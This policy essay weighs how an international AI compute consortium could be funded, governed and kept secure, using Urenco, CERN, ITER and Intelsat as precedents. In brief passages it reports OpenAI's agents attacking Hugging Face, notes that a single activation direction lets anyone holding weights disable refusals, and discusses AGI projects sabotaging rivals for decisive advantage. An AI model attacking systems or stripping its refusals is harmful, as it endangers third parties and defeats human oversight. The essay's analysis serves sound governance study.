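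Frequent funding rounds give the smaller members some leverage. A host that needs their money for the next generation of chips has a reason to accept inspections and honour the voting rules, whereas Urenco's partners had nothing comparable to withhold once a plant was running. The leverage would be weaker against a host as rich as the United States.

Members must also have a use for the computing capacity they pay for. Sieker argues that only leading AI developers generate enough work to fill clusters of the size Europe is planning, and that Europe has just one, Mistral. A government whose companies left their share of the cluster idle would be paying for capacity it didn't use, as Italy did at Eurodif, and would have to decide every few years whether to pay again.

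Private investors have found ways to manage the risk of short commitments. *GPU infrastructure*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes how Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised over $27 billion of debt for a data-centre project in Louisiana. Meta's lease runs for only four years at a time, but a guarantee of the site's remaining value gives investors some protection if Meta leaves. The paper adds that when equipment loses value quickly, lenders depend more on customer contracts than on the equipment's resale value.

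A consortium could ask each member for a similar guarantee, under which a member that dropped out before the next round would owe the others for part of the chips' lost value. A company that broke this promise would end up in court, but it is harder to make a government pay, as Iran found with its investment in Eurodif.

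## Published science and company secrets

A government that pays for new chips every few years will ask what it gets in return. CERN's members get scientific results that anyone can read. Urenco's owners get a share of the profits and keep the centrifuge designs secret. The founders of a joint cluster would have to decide which results to publish, share only with members, or keep inside the facility.

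### From open results to guarded ones

CERN has the most open rules. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The same article bans military work. A majority can't remove the publication rule, because an amendment needs the written acceptance of every member state. However, a government doesn't have to share information it already holds if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

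ITER's members also publish their scientific results, but only after allowing time to obtain patents or other protection. The US Department of Energy's copy of the founding treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, separates knowledge created in the project from "background" knowledge that a member or its suppliers already had or developed elsewhere. The owner's obligations to the other members depend on which kind of knowledge it is and how they want to use it.

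| | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created in the project | Free, permanent licence | Licence on terms as good as outsiders get | Owner encouraged to make a deal |
| Background, not secret, and needed for ITER | Free, permanent licence | Best efforts to supply the part or license it | Owner encouraged to make a deal |
| Background trade secret needed for ITER | Best efforts to sell a licence or the part | Best efforts to supply the part or license it | Owner encouraged to make a deal |

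The ITER Organization may use a supplier's trade secrets free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but it has to keep them confidential. Licences stay in force after a member withdraws, and no member has to transfer anything in breach of its own export-control laws. In *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, Takano (2016) describes a shared database in which members and contractors declare their inventions, and a yearly meeting of specialists from every member. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, one board supervises the inventions and another supervises the publications.

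The European organisation that developed space launchers in the 1960s falls between ITER and Urenco in openness. Its convention (UK government, 1964) restricted it to peaceful uses and gave member states free access to its results. Those results were sensitive because Britain had originally designed the rocket's lowest stage, Blue Streak, as a nuclear missile.

Urenco's partners signed an agreement on security and classification that took effect the same day, 4 March 1970, according to Verdragenbank's *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1970). The main treaty took effect more than sixteen months later. A joint cluster that kept its weights and training methods secret would therefore depart from CERN's example, and less sharply from ITER's, but it would follow a practice Urenco has had from the start.

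### How openness protects a laboratory

At CERN, outsiders do most of the science. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2015) reports about 11,000 outside users and 2,300 staff, and only about 100 of the staff were research physicists. The staff mostly build and run the machines. A host that wanted to use the laboratory for another purpose would have to hide the change from thousands of foreign scientists who know what the equipment does.

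Publication also removes most of the reason to hide a result. Physicists earn credit by publishing first, and those in a large collaboration share the same data. A government that told its physicists to hold something back would probably just lose the credit to colleagues from other countries. A thief gains little either, because

gain from theft = value of the information − value of what is already public,

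and at CERN the two values are nearly equal.

It is hard to know how much of CERN's safety comes from this openness, because CERN's results are harmless anyway. Eurochemic, the plutonium consortium, is a better test. Its open reports left its partners with little to hide from one another, but according to Pollack, the reports also helped North Korea.

Visiting scientists would also notice less at an AI cluster than at a particle physics laboratory, where a new detector can fill a cavern. A forbidden job runs on the same racks as a permitted one, and a visitor who sends questions to the model sees the answers but learns nothing about the work on the other chips.

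The bigger difficulty is that an AI cluster's main result is a trained model. If the owners followed CERN's rule literally, they would have to release the model's weights. Releasing them would keep the host from having sole possession of the model, as storing copies abroad would, but it would also give the model to criminals and hostile governments.

### How Urenco's partners watch each other in secret

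Urenco's governments publish almost nothing about centrifuges, but they are entitled to learn much about one another's conduct. Under the Treaty of Almelo (UK Treaty Series), their representatives consult and visit each other to make sure the safeguards work. A visitor to a restricted area needs clearance from his own government, which must tell the host's security agency in writing how long the clearance lasts and up to what level of secrecy it applies. The agency also receives a list of the subjects the visitor may ask about.

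The partners follow a common classification policy, and a country that receives a secret from a partner can't downgrade it without that partner's consent. Inventions from the joint research go to the joint companies, so a member can't legally keep them for itself. The Joint Committee can demand a report at any time from the agency in each country that protects the secrets. If anyone reasonably suspects that secret results of the joint work have leaked, the committee must be told without delay.

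How well these rights work depends on the officials who use them. Dutch officials had suspicions about Khan in 1975, but London learned of the affair years later. *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's summary of a German official's letter of December 1979, describes another lapse. That June the committee had asked Urenco, a company the partner governments supervise, to report on how those governments handled their classification rules. The committee's working group on security objected that the committee should have given the group the task, and pointed out that the treaty lets the committee demand reports from the official agencies.

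Secrecy covers the machines as well as the documents. The Treaty of Almelo protected classified equipment from the start, and the UK government's text of the partners' later agreement with France counts information built into centrifuge equipment as classified, however it is conveyed. A joint cluster would need a similar rule because its chips hold decrypted weights while they run a model, so an engineer with physical access to the chips is handling secret information.

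### What AI developers publish and withhold

Developers of the leading closed models usually publish a system card with each major release, which reports test scores, safety tests and known weaknesses. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, though they may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. Some developers also describe their failures, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

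AI companies generally keep secret the size of their models, details of the training data, the computing power they used and most of the training method. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it left all of these out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Belfield's figure for the compute behind GPT-4 is therefore an outsider's estimate. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, and sometimes a paper on the method, as DeepSeek did with R1, but they seldom release the training data.

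Competition explains much of this secrecy, and companies have an interest in attributing it to safety. But publishing results about dangerous abilities can be risky. If a developer reports exactly which flaws its model found in a widely used program, attackers can exploit them until the program's maker fixes them. Security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish later, much as ITER's members wait to publish an invention until they have protected it.

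Delaying publication works less well when no fix exists. A recipe for fine-tuning a model to plan attacks is still useful to an attacker a year later, and so are the model's weights. Even a vague announcement can help rivals by showing that a method is worth pursuing. For example, DeepSeek's researchers could see from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason at length could improve its results.

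### CERN's agreement with Mistral

CERN, which is bound by a publication rule, signed a statement of intent with the private French AI developer Mistral on 15 October 2026. They plan to build what CERN calls a Large Physics Model, trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now reconstruct each real collision with a chain of specialised programs. A single model would learn the whole chain, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help to evaluate designs for future detectors.

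Both sides presented the deal as sharing. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the resulting abilities could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". In an article published the same day, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticised companies that keep their advantages to themselves, according to CNA, a Singapore broadcaster. The deal gives Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets.

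A statement of intent leaves most of the hard terms for later. The partners gave no budget or timetable, and CERN did not announce who would own the model or whether outsiders could download its weights. CERN's convention dates from 1953, when results meant measurements and theories. A trained model could arguably count as either a result or a piece of equipment. If it is equipment, CERN could publish the physics and let Mistral keep the weights. Digital Watch's *CERN unveils AI strategy to advance research and operations* describes a strategy that favours both open use of AI and strategic partnerships, so it doesn't settle whether Mistral could keep the weights.

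The ban on military work raises a similar problem, because the convention binds CERN but not Mistral. Mistral's engineers could apply what they learn about training large models to a defence contract, and Mensch has publicly defended the company's work for the French military, according to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions. ITER's members dealt with a comparable risk by promising to use the material, equipment and technology they receive only for peaceful purposes. A joint cluster that hired a company to train its models would need such a promise from the company as well as from the governments.

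CERN can easily insist on openness because a model of proton collisions is of little use to a hacker, and the only loss from publishing it would be commercial. The owners of a general model would have to weigh openness against the harm that people could do with the model.

### What a "CERN for AI" would be for

People who call for a CERN for AI often have different institutions in mind. Frazier wants an international body to study the risks of AI, and draws lessons from CERN and the UN's climate panel. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants rival developers and countries to pool their expertise. He compares AI development today to a world where one person has to put up each building alone. The Centre for Future Generations wants an institution that would help Europe's economy from the start and could one day advance the most capable AI systems.

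RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such an organization, and sorts the overlapping descriptions into five concepts. To assess which concept might deliver the most value and what would make it hard to coordinate, it proposes using the business scholar Michael Porter's "five forces" model, which companies use to judge how attractive an industry is. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

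Applied roughly to secrecy, the model suggests that secret and open bodies each have advantages. A joint cluster that trained frontier AI models in secret would face strong rivals, powerful suppliers such as Nvidia, and substitutes in the form of open-weight models. A body that published safety research would have few rivals, because companies have less reason to pay for work that everyone can use. But its members would get nothing that outsiders didn't, so each would be tempted to let the others pay. CERN's members pay anyway, partly because their physicists get to use the machines.

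Porter designed the five forces model to explain profits, so it does not capture the main benefit of the Forethought plan, which is that no government would control superintelligence alone. The value of any partnership also depends on what others release. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* bases its four scenarios for American and European cooperation on two variables, the openness of advanced models and where AI creates its value.

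### Opening the safety work and closing the rest

An obvious compromise would be to open inspection and safety research to all members and keep the methods for making models more capable closed. The Centre for Future Generations proposes something similar, with outside teams working openly under programme directors and in-house teams working under tighter security. The in-house teams would also integrate breakthroughs, since they can exchange ideas quickly. Ideas can easily move from the open teams to the secure ones, but anything going the other way would need review.

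Inspection results are easier to share than training methods. The partners need to know which jobs ran, who approved them, whether anyone copied the model weights and what went wrong. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed within its approved size without learning the training method.

Safety research is harder to separate from capability research. In one well-known method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate more highly. Researchers worried about safety helped develop this method to make AI systems do what people want. It later became a large part of how companies turned raw language models into products they could sell. A consortium that had published it as safety work would have given away one of the decade's most valuable capability methods.

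Safety findings can also help an attacker directly. In 2024 researchers found that, in a range of open-weight models, one pattern of internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. This helps developers understand how refusals work, and it lets anyone who has the weights switch refusals off. Test results can help attackers too, but the owners could share only part of them. For example, they could tell every member that a model can break into a power company's network while keeping the details of the attack secret.

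Reviewers would sometimes misjudge which documents are safe to publish. Suppose the staff write 1,000 technical documents a year, 20 of which would help an attacker. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of those, two would still get out each year, and nobody could recall them. Wrongly holding back a document does less harm, because the owners can release it later. This is a reason to keep doubtful documents closed at first, then release ordinary training methods after perhaps a year, when rivals may have found them anyway.

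If the host's officials decided what counted as a capability method, they could also hide a forbidden project from the partners by putting it in that category. Urenco's unanimity rule would not fully solve this, because the outcome of a disagreement would still depend on who can see the document until it is settled. The treaty could set a separate default for each audience, so that a disputed document stays closed to the public but open to cleared inspectors from every member. Those inspectors would take some know-how home, and the owners would have to accept that, because partners who cannot inspect the closed part of the cluster cannot tell whether the host is misusing it.

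## State shareholders and private AI companies

The right to inspect the closed part of a joint cluster is of little use unless it binds the site's operator, which might be a private company. With a cluster, it matters who owns the building and chips, who operates them, who owns the model, and who may order its use.

Urenco owns its enrichment plants, runs them through subsidiaries in each host country, and decides how far to enrich the uranium, within limits set by its partner governments. Customers usually supply their own uranium and pay to have it enriched, so Urenco doesn't own the product.

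At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the four roles are split among several parties. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the site with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the chips. OpenAI rents the computing power, owns the models and decides who may use them. The American government owns none of this, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. A group of countries that bought the buildings at Abilene would become Oracle's landlord but have no say over the models.

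### How Germany controls a company it doesn't own

Urenco has always had private shareholders. Britain and the Netherlands each hold a third through a state holding company, and E.ON and RWE hold the German third through a joint holding company. Shares have changed hands since 1971, but Hibbs and Rengifo report that each third has stayed with owners in its own country.

The shares bring money and a say in the business. Dividends for 2025 came to €300 million in total, or about €50 million for each of the two utilities, according to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*. Each shareholder also appoints its own non-executive directors, according to Urenco's *GRI Content Index 2025*, and the board approves budgets, large projects and acquisitions.

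Authority over the spread of centrifuge technology comes from the Treaty of Almelo. The German government owns no shares in Urenco but can veto any decision of the treaty's Joint Committee, while E.ON and RWE, which own a third of the company, have no seat on the committee. The committee also considers any change in Urenco's ownership but takes no part in day-to-day business.

When Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States, the American government had to sign a treaty in 1992 accepting the Almelo conditions before classified information could go there. France had to do the same in 2005 before Areva could buy into the centrifuge joint venture.

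### The sale that never happened

In April 2013 the British government said it would go ahead with plans to sell some or all of its third of Urenco, with Dutch and German agreement, according to Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*. E.ON and RWE had wanted to sell for over a decade. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the existing structure, but in May it agreed to sell too, partly because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company. Press reports named possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

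Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would probably not help nuclear weapons spread, because governments, not shareholders, would still guard the centrifuge designs and approve new plants. The private German owners had not challenged the governments' authority over secrets, and there was little reason to expect a new owner to succeed if it tried.

The Dutch government still wanted more protection. It asked for the three governments to have the right to:

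- approve each shareholder and the size of its holding;
- take away a shareholder's voting rights;
- dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation risks;
- oversee new enrichment contracts.

British and German officials and interested buyers warned that these conditions would put purchasers off. Negotiations over a new structure for Urenco continued until November 2016, when E.ON and RWE rejected it. They said it would reduce the company's value and make a sale almost impossible, according to the German news report *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON*.

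The episode only partly tests whether public control survives private ownership, because nobody sold. The German third is better evidence, since treaty control has coexisted with private shareholders there for decades. But those shareholders were domestic utilities with other business to protect, so it is unclear how a foreign investment fund would have behaved.

The failed sale does show that strong public rights can lower the price of a company, but some buyers accept them anyway. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government took a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. The government paid nothing for the share and has no claim on the profits.

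### Where the treaty ran out

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restore a domestic supply of military reactor fuel. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for its armed forces in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended its own production in 1992.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether the other partners could refuse the request. The Treaty of Almelo bans the joint companies from making weapon-grade uranium for bombs, but this ban doesn't cover submarine fuel. The treaty's ban on commercial use of centrifuges outside the partnership wouldn't cover a military plant either. Neither the Joint Committee nor its counterpart for the joint venture has an explicit power to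 deny centrifuges to a member.

A partner that objected would have to act through the company. Urenco and the French firm Orano, formerly Areva, each own half of the centrifuge maker, so a government could tell its representatives to vote against supplying the plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects the project to go ahead. The Dutch government has told its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate, and that when the partners founded the company, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. It is unclear whether anyone wrote that reservation down.

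Germany had said nothing publicly by July. In November, German newspapers reported that Berlin planned to buy E.ON's and RWE's shares in Urenco for geostrategic reasons (Käckenhoff and Hansen 2026, *Medien*). The draft 2027 budget included a new €4 billion item for energy shareholdings. The government and the utilities declined to comment, but sources in parliament confirmed the plan to dpa-AFX (*ROUNDUP/Berichte* 2026). The two utilities reportedly want to leave because Germany no longer has nuclear power stations and because Urenco is taking on more military work at Britain's request.

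Germany's planned purchase of RWE's and E.ON's shares in Urenco would probably not be final before mid-2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by 24-ore in *Gjermania planifikon të blejë aksionet e RWE dhe E.ON në Urenco*. Stenlund (2026), in *Tysklands energiplan*, cites German government sources who say the aim is to keep Urenco under European control.

Germany could already use the Joint Committee to block a sale to an outsider, so preventing one doesn't fully explain spending up to €4 billion. It may just want a willing owner for the German third. But the shares would also give it a direct say in the company decisions that the treaty leaves to shareholders, which now include military ones.

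A joint AI cluster could have the same gap. If its treaty banned members only from building competing commercial clusters, a member could use the methods its engineers had learned to build a separate military cluster at home and argue that it had complied. The partners could object only if the treaty also covered military use, or if the member still needed something from a company in which they had votes.

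### Who owns AI clusters in 2026

Five American technology companies have most of the world's AI computing power. They often own the chips, run the cluster and train their own models on it, so they come closest to Urenco's arrangement, except that no partner governments are involved.

Smaller cloud providers buy chips and rent them out, often with financial backing from a larger company. Clifford Chance describes how Nvidia invested in Lambda, which bought Nvidia's chips and rented some of the capacity back to Nvidia. Google has guaranteed lease payments owed by another provider, Fluidstack, and this may encourage Fluidstack to use Google's chips. A supplier or guarantor that owns none of a cluster may therefore have the most influence over it.

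Special-purpose companies exist only to hold particular assets and the debt that paid for them. Blue Owl created one to issue the debt for Meta's Louisiana project, which keeps the data centre off Meta's balance sheet. xAI has rented chips from a similar company, which the investment firm Valor set up to buy about $5.4 billion of equipment.

Clifford Chance notes that contracts still need step-in rights and the ability to replace a party that isn't performing. If a consortium borrowed privately to fund a cluster, a bank might acquire the right to install a new operator, and the treaty would have to give the member governments a veto over the replacement. Europe's planned gigafactories may face this problem, because EU agencies would provide only about a third of the money.

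Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, have also bought shares in private AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of four initial shareholders in Stargate, the venture behind OpenAI's large data centres. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

An earlier purchase shows more clearly that a state can invest heavily in a company without gaining a say in its decisions. In March 2024 a subsidiary of Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares, roughly 3 per cent of the company, carried no votes. Abu Dhabi would profit if Anthropic's models did well, but it gained no right to choose a director or object to a customer. Iran was in a similar position as a Eurodif shareholder, although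 Eurodif had promised it fuel.

### A company as a country's representative

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought took as its model, let a private company, Comsat, represent its largest member, the United States. A 1962 American law created Comsat to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Half its shares went to telecommunications companies and half to the public. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed the other three. Comsat cast the American vote in Intelsat and managed the system for all the members.

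American officials had disagreed about the arrangement, as Forethought recounts. The Defense Department wanted private ownership because it expected legislation for public ownership to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments. The compromise worked quickly. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it offered, and ordered the first satellite before the international agreement existed. The compromise also gave the government more influence than it would have had over AT&T, the telephone company that was likely to build its own system.

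The main objection is that Comsat had a conflict of interest, because it was supposed to run the system for everyone while representing the richest member and earning profits for its own shareholders. The voting rules restrained it a little, since important decisions needed some allied votes. But if members disagreed about the budget, contracts or launches for 60 days, the votes needed on top of the American share fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could not block such a decision permanently.

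Intelsat's partners used the permanent agreements of 1973 to take management away from Comsat, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Each government got one vote in an assembly, while the members that invested in and used the system voted in a separate body, in proportion to their usage. This was closer to Urenco's division between its Joint Committee and its board.

An AI company would have a greater conflict of interest than Comsat did. Congress created Comsat solely to develop an international satellite system, whereas OpenAI or Google would bring existing investors and models that compete with the consortium's. A company that knew the consortium's plans could adjust its products before anyone else.

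### Contracting the work out

Under the Forethought plan, the project would pay existing AI companies to develop its models. Comsat similarly awarded Intelsat's technical work to firms by competition. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms matched the others on price and quality. Members also had free access to the resulting inventions and technical data.

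Hiring a private AI company would spare governments from building a laboratory from nothing, because these companies already have the researchers and the software to keep thousands of chips working together. The consortium could own the chips and weights and pay the company for a service. If the company performed badly, the consortium could in principle hire another.

Few companies could do the work, and most of them are American. The contractor would learn the most, so the members would depend on its judgement, as Eurodif's shareholders depended on France's. A treaty could require the contractor to give members access to the training methods, as Intelsat's members had access to inventions, but a company whose main asset is its methods would charge heavily for that or refuse to bid.

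The contractor might also change hands. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company less than a year later. Urenco's ownership has been more stable for over fifty years, but its Joint Committee still has to consider every proposed change in ownership. A consortium would need a similar right to review changes in its contractor's ownership, and its own trained staff to keep the cluster running if it had to end the contract.

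### Open global investment

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler alternative, open global investment, with no joint cluster or founding treaty. Governments, pension funds and individuals around the world would buy shares in the companies that already develop frontier AI. The countries where those companies are based would regulate them, as they regulate other industries.

The case for states buying shares in private AI companies is mostly practical. It needs no agreement among nine governments, current owners would resist it less than nationalisation, and each country could choose how much to buy. Bostrom also sees keeping companies separate from the state as a safeguard, because a company's project needs the approval of both the company and the host government, while a government-run project needs only the government's. Widespread ownership might also discourage the host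 from seizing the company, since it would be taking property from its own citizens' pension funds as well as from its allies.

Critics object that the plan would make a small group of founders and early investors enormously rich, but the bigger problem for the partners in a joint cluster is that shares distribute profits much better than control. A country with 2 per cent of a company gets 2 per cent of its dividends as long as the host respects property rights. If the host seizes the company, the shares may be worth nothing, so they pay out when the country least needs protection.

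Even a large shareholder may not control an AI company. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of its commercial arm and a non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent, but the foundation had the power to appoint the board. Foreign governments could buy a quarter of such a company without gaining the power to stop it from accepting a military contract.

Treaty rights could fill part of that gap. The host could promise foreign shareholders advance notice of certain uses, or let their governments jointly veto those uses, as the Dutch wanted to do at Urenco. But this would require the kind of agreement the plan was meant to avoid.

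### What governments have obtained so far

Governments have mostly gained information from AI developers, but very little power to stop them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let an American government institute test their models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking requests switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is considerable access, but neither arrangement lets the testers forbid a release.

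On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company decides how to respond to any problems its auditor finds.

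The accord differs from the Treaty of Almelo in ways that matter to other countries. The treaty binds governments, which must make the companies comply, and gives each government one vote on who may receive the technology. Only one government signed the accord, and Britain and the Netherlands, which would be founders in the Forethought plan, got nothing from it.

Two other measures come a little closer to Urenco's controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators would resemble the partner-country staff at an enrichment plant but would not represent any government. The United States also decides which countries may buy advanced American chips, much as the Joint Committee decides on centrifuge exports. But it makes those decisions alone and has reversed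 them for the sake of trade.

An ally can still withhold things American companies need. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's lithography machines, and could use those licenses to bargain for a say in how the companies use their models. So far it has no such say, whereas in the Urenco dispute over Brazil it had a right to object to a partner's sale before any uranium left the plant.

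## What a member gains by leaving

The Dutch objection to the Brazilian contract worked because West Germany wanted to stay in Urenco. Every member of a consortium can compare what it gets by staying with what it might get alone. In its simplest form, a member stays if

s × V ≥ q × W − C

where V is the value of the joint project, s is the member's share of it, W is the value of winning alone, q is the member's chance of winning if it leaves, and C is the penalty its former partners can impose.

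Suppose a member has a quarter share and V and W are both 100, so staying is worth 25. If the penalty is 10, leaving is worth 100q − 10, which is better for the member if q is above 0.35. If the penalty is 50, leaving is better only if q is above 0.75.

The penalty matters less as the stakes rise. If V and W were both 1,000, a penalty of 10 would put the threshold at 0.26 and a penalty of 50 at 0.30. W can also be larger than V, because an advantage over other countries partly disappears when those countries share it. With V at 100, W at 400 and a penalty of 10, the member would leave if it had a 9 per cent chance of winning.

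Real governments also care about alliances and reputation, and a cautious one would want better odds than these before leaving. But the condition includes two things a consortium's designers can raise, a member's share and the penalty for leaving. They have much less influence over how much winning alone is worth.

### Small prizes at Urenco, CERN and ITER

Dominating the commercial enrichment market alone was never worth much. At the prices and demand of 2004 and 2005, the world market was worth about $4 billion a year, and several suppliers with spare capacity were competing for it. A country that left Urenco to sell enrichment by itself would have competed with its former partners and Russia for a share of that market.

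A bomb would have been a larger gain, but Britain already had one, and West Germany and the Netherlands had American protection. One country getting the bomb also doesn't prevent others from getting it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and other countries have since built their own.

At CERN and ITER, each member pays part of the cost and gets nearly all of the scientific knowledge. Its share s of that knowledge is close to 1 however little it pays, so it would gain by leaving only if it could do better research alone than all the other members could do together.

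Members of an AI consortium could share some benefits in the same way, such as a model that helps doctors, but not a military lead over one another.

### The case that the leader takes most

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate everyone else. It might build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage rival AI projects. They call this speculative, and also describe a future in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

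The argument has three premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The developer with the best AI therefore pulls further ahead.
3. A wide enough lead gives lasting economic or military dominance.

### AI that does AI research

The first premise has the most evidence. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems did 26 per cent of its own AI research and development with only broad human direction, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

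These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the share of work they had led. Spending on agents measures how much researchers use them, not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them about four times as productive, whereas technical workers in a wider survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and a controlled study of tools from early 2025 found that they slowed experienced programmers down. AI has improved a lot since then, so it very probably speeds up AI research now, but nobody outside the companies has measured by how much.

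### Whether a lead widens

A feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to keep speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff or chips. In their model this happens if

return to research × boost to research × boost to capability > 1.

The return to research is how fast AI algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. The boost to research is how much extra research effort the developer gets from a slightly more capable model. The boost to capability is how much more capable better algorithms make a model. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the boost to capability at about 6.5, so the product of all three exceeds 1 only if the boost to research is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch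 AI's index of model capabilities would therefore have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the actual figure is probably lower. On these numbers, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

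The margin is smaller than it looks, though. The return of 1 assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same paper also gives an estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would sustain itself if the fourfold gain were real. But research effort has probably grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the boost from better models is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

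Other researchers disagree about what would happen next:

- Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years.
- Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't run away to infinity unless the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Today each trip round the loop includes building and testing a new model.
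- Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding more agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition.

Even a self-sustaining loop wouldn't necessarily help the leader more than its rivals, because they would all speed up if they all used similar AI to do research. How long past leads have lasted is therefore relevant.

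### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 model had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top position changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

This is good evidence that no company has turned an early lead into a permanent one, but it overstates how contested the top position is. Epoch AI counts each new top model as a change, including when OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini. It also counts any rise in the score, including some too small to be statistically meaningful.

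A consortium's members are countries, and the lead in AI has never passed from one country to another. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap has persisted but has not obviously grown. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

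Anyone can download an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind the leading ones shows how soon an ability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January to May 2026 by finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leader. An earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

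The true lag may be longer, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively for public tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests sometimes run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

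A steady lag in time doesn't settle the second premise, because the same lag could come to cover much more progress. Suppose one country follows another's path six months behind. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

Open-weight models also make leaving less risky. A country that leaves a consortium and fails can still download a fairly recent model. If that fallback were worth 10, the member with a quarter share and a penalty of 10 would leave once its chance of winning passed 0.28, instead of 0.35. A shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models would make the fallback better, but it would also make winning worth less.

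### Whether a wide lead would give lasting dominance

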